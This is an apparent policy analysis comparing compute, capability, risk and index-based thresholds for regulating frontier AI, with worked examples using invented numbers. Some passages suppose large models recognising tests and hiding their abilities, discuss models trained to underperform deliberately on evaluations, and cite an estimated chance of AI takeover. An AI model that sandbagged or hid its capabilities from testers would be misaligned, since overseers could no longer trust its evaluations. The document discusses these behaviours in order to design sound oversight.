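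Dean and Larsen think this basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat. Two of the attacks that worry them most are using chips left out of the company's accounts and misclassifying research that improves capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, similarly argues that companies could get around almost any limit on AI research by using compute that nobody effectively monitors. Dean and Larsen estimate that additional measures could hold the error to about 6% even under strong pressure, but auditors have yet to confirm this at a real company.

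An error of 6% hardly matters when checking a cut from 66% to 20%, but it matters a great deal when enforcing a fixed limit on training. If a company with 100,000 H100s hid 6% of its compute, those 6,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two days at the speed the treaty assumes, but would need more than five years to reach Aguirre's 10²⁷. A low ceiling therefore requires a much more accurate accounting of chips than a high one. A government that wanted to cheat would also have more ways to hide chips than a company does.

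### Existing models, split runs and harmless uses

Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the treaty's limit for new models by mid-2025, and anyone can download some of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't take these models back, so they would let people keep using them but cap further training at 10²³ FLOP. The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took nearly twice that, so the rule would have stopped it. Distilling R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model took at most about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, so the treaty might have required approval for it but would not have prohibited it.

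This answer was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. The treaty is supposed to preserve access to current, safe AI, but OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra as critically dangerous in cybersecurity. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and wrote that once a trained system can cause a catastrophe or do much of AI research, governments must control its use as well as its training, which would take more invasive measures. Aguirre's cap on speed is one such control, but at 10²⁰ FLOP/s it would not restrict most uses of such a model.

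A developer might also divide one large run into many small ones. A hundred separate sets of 16 H100s could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster. Scher and colleagues rely on slow connections to prevent this, because joint training is difficult over the ordinary internet. Under their draft, chips in different places count as one cluster if they share a fast link or work together on a job, and developers may not move chips to avoid the limit. A developer that trained one model in several stages would need approval for each stage above 10²² FLOP, so inspectors could notice the pattern.

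The treaty's restrictions on harmless uses are harder to avoid. Training ESM3, a protein-design model, took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would ban a new model trained with the same amount of compute unless it received an exemption. Exemptions could cover medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests, even above the main limit, but either the US or China could veto them. Either country could also block a monitored training run, and might do so to hold back a rival's industry.

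Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up useful new abilities and the American lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Owners could keep their data centres and run existing models, but people with small clusters might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these losses. A reader who thinks the chance is much smaller has little reason to accept a limit this low.

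Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a narrower alternative in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They would define in advance when automated AI research becomes severely risky and, if the research passes that threshold, give companies incentives to move resources away from the most dangerous work. Existing products could continue to spread, or spread faster. But the threshold would be a capability trigger, and METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic showed how hard it is to tell when automated research has crossed one.

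## Ways of combining the triggers, tried on the same models

With the ceilings of 2025, companies, lawmakers and researchers have found six ways to use compute in a rule about dangerous AI:

- Either: a model moves to the higher level if it passes a compute line or a capability line, as in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 table.
- Both: a model moves up only if it meets two conditions. California and New York use this form, though they pair compute with revenue instead of capability.
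- Filter: a regulator tests only the models above a compute line, and the results set the level. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill comes close to this.
- Presumption: a model above the compute line is in the higher level unless its developer shows that it lacks the capabilities, as in the EU.
- Schedule: growth in compute determines when a developer tests, but only the results can change the level. Anthropic did this until February 2026.
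- Ceiling: capabilities set the level up to a compute limit that nobody may exceed, as in the institute's 2025 tiers.

This section compares ways of combining the triggers on four invented models, using a compute line at 10²⁶ FLOP, a ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP, and a capability line at substantial help with a bioweapon. Two of the models are large, trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP each. One gives substantial help with a bioweapon, and the other is a video generator with no knowledge of biology. The two small models were trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. One is a distilled copy that retains its parent model's knowledge of biology, and the other only translates text.

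| Rule | Large and capable | Large and weak | Small and capable | Small and weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Higher | Higher (false alarm) | Higher, if somebody tests it | Lower |
| Both | Higher | Lower | Lower (miss) | Lower |
| Filter | Higher, after a test | Lower, after a test | Lower, untested (miss) | Lower, untested |
| Presumption | Higher | Higher until the developer rebuts it | Lower unless the regulator designates it | Lower |
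| Schedule | Higher, after a test | Lower, after a test | Higher, but perhaps months late | Lower |
| Ceiling | Banned | Banned (false alarm) | Higher, if somebody tests it | Lower |

Every rule puts the small translator in the lower level and the large capable model under tighter control. The rules give different results for the video generator and the distilled copy. A ceiling is the strictest rule for the video generator, because it bans the model even if the developer shows that it is harmless. At 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is below the ceiling, the same generator would go into the lower level.

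The distilled copy is harder to classify. Three of the rules can put it in the higher level, but only after a test, and its compute is too low to give anyone a reason to run one. Keep the Future Human proposes counting the parent model's compute, which would put the copy over the compute threshold. That wouldn't help with a small model whose developer had found a better training method.

### An example with invented numbers

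The table holds only if the tests are accurate. Suppose instead that both triggers make mistakes, and that 10 of 100 models are dangerous. Compute flags 8 of the dangerous models and 12 of the 90 harmless ones. Tests on all 100 would flag 7 dangerous models and 3 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and real error rates are unknown.

Suppose also that the errors are independent, so a dangerous model that compute misses is no more or less likely than the others to pass the tests, and the same goes for false alarms among the harmless models. Compute then misses a dangerous model 20% of the time and tests miss one 30% of the time. Under the "either" rule, a dangerous model escapes only if both miss it:

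dangerous models caught = 10 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.3) = 9.4

A harmless model avoids a false alarm only if neither trigger flags it. Compute leaves 78 of the 90 alone, and tests leave 87 alone:

false alarms = 90 × (1 − 78/90 × 87/90) = 14.6

If a model has to trip both triggers, the probabilities of being flagged multiply instead:

dangerous models caught = 10 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 5.6

false alarms = 90 × 12/90 × 3/90 = 0.4

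| Rule | Dangerous models caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 90 | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Tests alone | 7 | 3 | 100 |
| Either | 9.4 | 14.6 | 80 |
| Both, testing every model | 5.6 | 0.4 | 100 |
| Filter: test only what compute flags | 5.6 | 0.4 | 20 |

A filter gives exactly the same result as "both" with a fifth of the testing, because a test can't change the level of a model that is already below the compute threshold. This saves a lot of work when a test takes experts several weeks. Similarly, "either" needs only 80 tests, because the 20 models above the compute threshold are in the higher level regardless of their test results.

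Requiring either trigger instead of both catches 3.8 more dangerous models and adds 14.2 false alarms, or about 3.7 false alarms for each extra catch. If the higher level only requires registration, that is well worth it. If the higher level amounts to a ban, the "either" rule blocks about 15 harmless models to stop 9 dangerous ones, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a single miss would be.

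The results of a presumption can fall anywhere between those of compute alone and those of the filter, depending on which rebuttals the regulator accepts. If the regulator accepts none, there are 8 catches and 12 false alarms, as with compute alone. If it accepts any clean test, there are 5.6 catches and 0.4 false alarms, as with the filter. The standard of proof matters as much as the compute line, so it is a problem that nobody yet knows what the European Commission will accept.

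### When the errors are correlated

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Small developers may have little skill at drawing out dangerous abilities, so tests would tend to miss the same small models that compute misses. In the extreme case, both of the dangerous models below the compute line are among the three that pass the tests. "Either" then catches 8, the same as compute alone, and "both" catches 7, the same as tests alone.

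The correlation could also be reversed. If large models are better at recognising tests and hiding abilities, the tests might miss three large models and catch both small ones. The "either" rule would then catch all 10 models, and the "both" rule would catch only 5.

The numbers of models caught by the "either" and "both" rules always add up to 15, because compute catches 8 and tests catch 7. When the two triggers miss more of the same models, "both" catches more and "either" catches fewer. An "either" rule is therefore most useful when the triggers miss different models, and adding a second trigger that misses the same ones gains nothing.

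A regulator that uses a filter can't tell which of these cases it is in, because it never tests the 80 models below the line and so has no record of what it missed. Testing a small random sample of them would at least give it an estimate.

### Why a power to designate matters

Under a filter, two of the ten dangerous models go untested because they fall below the compute line, so better tests would not catch them. The EU's power to designate models below its compute line is meant for cases like these. If the regulator picks 10 models from below the line to test, and both dangerous ones are among them, the tests catch 1.4 of the two on average. That brings the average total to 7 with 30 tests, the same number that testing all 100 models would catch.

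This works only if the regulator has some idea which models to examine. Ten models picked at random from the 80 would include a dangerous one only about a quarter of the time. Leads could come from benchmark scores, reports of misuse, whistleblowers, or a developer's known use of a frontier model for distillation. The regulator would also need staff to follow these leads, since the designation power would change very little without them.

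### Three thresholds with different jobs

Labelling ten models "dangerous", as the example did, requires a decision about how much danger is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses a third kind of threshold to make that decision, one that directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable at one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

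Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to justify where the other thresholds are set, and capability thresholds to decide when a model needs more safeguards or its developer has to pause. They would use compute thresholds to select models for scrutiny and for early precautions, such as security against theft, but not to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

To turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold, a company or regulator builds a risk model that maps the steps from a capability to the harm. It then looks for the capability level at which the estimated risk becomes unacceptable, and for safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

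Invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a government will accept an added risk of one successful bioweapon attack in 1,000 years, or 0.1% a year. Its analysts think that ten groups try each year and that each has a 0.01% chance of success without AI. If a model multiplies every group's chance by *u*, then:

added risk per year = 10 × 0.01% × (*u* − 1)

The added risk reaches 0.1% when *u* is 2, so the capability threshold is a doubling of a group's chance of success. If safeguards keep nine of the ten groups from getting any help, the threshold rises to an elevenfold increase. The same risk limit therefore gives different capability thresholds for models with and without safeguards.

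The calculation also shows the method's weakness, which is that the line depends on how many groups try to make a bioweapon each year. If 100 groups try instead of ten, the line for an unprotected model falls from 2 to 1.1, and intelligence agencies could easily be wrong by a factor of ten about how many people are trying in secret. The tests are no more precise. Across all tasks in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the success rate with models was about 1.4 times the rate without them, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 that includes both lines.

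Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates are still highly unreliable, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They still see advantages in writing the thresholds down. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would let a company check that its limits for hacking and biology allow similar amounts of risk. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk a finished model poses is acceptable. The drawback is that thresholds give a company more reason to produce a low estimate.

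They also criticise companies for setting capability thresholds in 2024 mostly by asking whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe, and not how likely that was. This can make thresholds too strict when, for example, malicious actors have no access to the model.

### How well the division of labour holds up

The part about compute has held up reasonably well, provided that a regulator can also act on models below the threshold. Capability thresholds look less reliable than they did in 2024. The division gives them the most important decision, and the 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that a test can fail to settle it. Requiring the developer to rule out the danger helps, because it specifies what happens when the evidence is unclear. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends setting thresholds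 with a margin of safety and aiming for "good, not perfect" ones.

Raman and colleagues doubt that a risk estimate for a rare or novel catastrophe can produce a threshold, since the estimate may only give a very wide range. They also object that thresholds for spectacular misuse leave out harms that build up slowly, such as large-scale discrimination or damage to democratic norms. Neither compute nor a hacking test tracks those harms well, because they depend mostly on who uses a model and for what. They probably need a different kind of rule.

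Numerical risk limits may be workable sooner for cybersecurity than for other risks. Caputo and colleagues point out that companies already report many attacks, and that AI hacking should cause minor harm before major harm because attackers exploit weak systems first. Analysts can use those incidents to correct their estimates. For risks without such a record, Caputo and colleagues would define tiers by scenarios or, if scenarios don't work, by capabilities.

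AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, gives risk thresholds a much bigger role. Independent assessors would work inside each company with employee-level access, and the government could require the company to keep the existential risk it poses below a limit, for example 1% a month. At that limit, three companies would together have about a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe within 17 months. The project calls this limit enormously high but thinks unrestrained development at that stage would be worse, with a 75% chance of AI takeover in its example.

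The AI Futures Project considers this the ideal system if governments run it well, because a company could continue its work by making its methods safer. But risk assessment is subjective, so companies would press the assessors for low risk estimates, and a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. A limit on compute is harder to abuse in that way because it applies equally to every company.

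### Triggers on a capability index

A capability test that is as easy to compare as a compute count would solve many of these problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the leading candidate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as a composite of nearly 40 benchmarks. The method works like an exam in which students answer different questions. It fits a curve for each benchmark:

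expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. From these curves, an analyst can estimate a model's capability using whichever benchmarks it was tested on, and compare it with a model from years earlier that was tested on others. According to hugobowne's notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used an index of this kind when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview.

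In November 2026, the LessWrong user ptd (2026) proposed a trigger on this scale in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. AI companies would spend a quarter of their compute on safety by the time models reach 205 points, and a larger share as capabilities grow further. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a model would reach 205 in about spring 2029.

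The 25% is the midpoint of the 20–30% of capital costs that nuclear plants often spend on safety. The 205 is based on the cost of disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion, and the damage from the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, "arguably" the worst AI attack so far, at $3–6 billion. ptd then assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, because 5 points used to correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Chernobyl is about seven to eight doublings above the Binance hack, which gives a score of 203 to 208.

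This derivation is very weak, as ptd largely admits. Nothing suggests that the damage from the worst attack doubles whenever models can do tasks twice as long, and the estimate rests on a single hack. The number also comes late. The proposal cites a forecast that AI will outperform the best human experts at about 210, which is only 5 points higher, or about four months later at 14 points a year. The number's real purpose is political. ptd thinks that companies could accept a modest commitment with a clear trigger, and that it would set a precedent for stricter ones.

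An index score has its own margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range covers about six months of progress at the recent rate, so regulators would know roughly when a model was near the threshold but would still have to settle disputes about particular models.

For the distilled copy in the four-model table, an index should do much better than a compute count, because it would measure the copy's general ability regardless of how much compute its training used. But Epoch AI tests frontier models first and has less complete results for small ones, so someone would have to pay for that testing. Caputo and colleagues also warn about "jagged" models, which are much stronger in some areas than in others. A general index can miss a model that is mediocre on 38 benchmarks but exceptionally good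 at designing viruses.

METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier, addresses part of this problem. The developer regularly checks that its best models are below a general capability threshold and separate thresholds for early signs of danger, and that it hasn't trained them on more biological data than usual. If a model fails any check, stricter rules apply. The developer uses compute only to forecast when a future model will cross a threshold. This reverses the order that Heim and Koessler proposed. The checks seem a better filter than compute wherever somebody can run the benchmarks cheaply, but they can't replace a compute threshold for duties that start before training.

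The AI Futures Project would use an index to adjust rules for a whole company. The company would start with minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research that it has to publish. The government would change these shares as measured capabilities rose. Companies might then train their models to do badly on the tests. The project suggests private benchmarks, and thinks auditors could expose deliberate underperformance by training the models further on the tested tasks.

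### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different common measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and its logarithm is an average over every token:

log-perplexity = average of −log(probability that the model gave to the actual next token)

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, where a lower number means better predictions. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* sets out the same plan as a series of capability thresholds, each with safeguards that developers must demonstrate before going further.

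Like Anthropic's old effective compute, this measure depends on a model's loss, so it would catch an efficient model that a raw operation count misses. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that comparing companies is harder because Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log-perplexity of 700. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their averages per token are 0.70 and 0.56, and only the first model appears to be above the limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this isn't hard, and dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens would make most of the adjustment.

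A more serious problem is that letting a model reason step by step greatly increases its abilities but does not lower its perplexity. Pachocki himself lists this drawback, according to Mint's *Explained*. A perplexity limit would therefore have missed most of what DeepSeek gained by turning V3 into R1. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Zach Stein-Perlman added that developers could probably raise a model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives but agrees that a limit on pre-training alone is not enough.

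The proposal does not yet specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Until it does, it offers a unit of measurement more than a trigger.

### Who may move each line, and how fast

Every one of these lines will need to move, so the procedure for moving it matters as much as the starting number.

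| Line | Who may move it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability thresholds | The company, with its board's approval | As soon as the board approves |
| The secret US hacking threshold | The executive branch | At any time, without public notice |
| The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or member states object | Months, including up to three for objections |
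| California's and New York's 10²⁶ FLOP | The state legislature | As long as a new law takes |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's 10²⁶ FLOP | The energy secretary proposes a change and Congress passes a joint resolution | About as long as a new law takes |
| The treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP | The agreement's technical head, then the US and China | At once for 30 days, and longer only if both countries approve |

Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's abilities in cybersecurity double every five months. At that rate, these abilities would grow about 1.5-fold during the three months that the EU allows for objections, and more than fivefold if a legislature took a year to pass an amendment. On speed alone, a company or a spy agency has a clear advantage.

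The people who can change a safety requirement fastest may also have the most to gain from changing it. When Anthropic narrowed its security requirement days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt called its justification dubious in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*. He suspected that the company had been out of compliance before the change, and complained that outsiders had to take its word that it hadn't been. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member defends the 2026 rewrite by saying that the company should respond flexibly rather than tie itself "to the mast". But if a company can drop a commitment under pressure, the commitment gives little protection in the situation it was written for.

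Letting a regulator move the thresholds raises a different fear. Under the FRONTIER Act, the full licensing rules would apply only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. Zvi recounts in *AI #179 Part 2* that one early reader still condemned the bill because the regulator could change those thresholds. The reader feared that a government would use this power against open models. Supporters of strict rules have the opposite worry, that an official friendly to the industry could raise the thresholds so that fewer companies are covered.

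The draft treaty's temporary emergency changes partly address both. A domestic law could copy them for compute thresholds. Officials could immediately lower a threshold for a fixed period when a small model showed a dangerous ability, while a permanent change or any increase would need a vote. Developers would still face sudden new duties, so this power would suit testing and reporting requirements much better than a ban.
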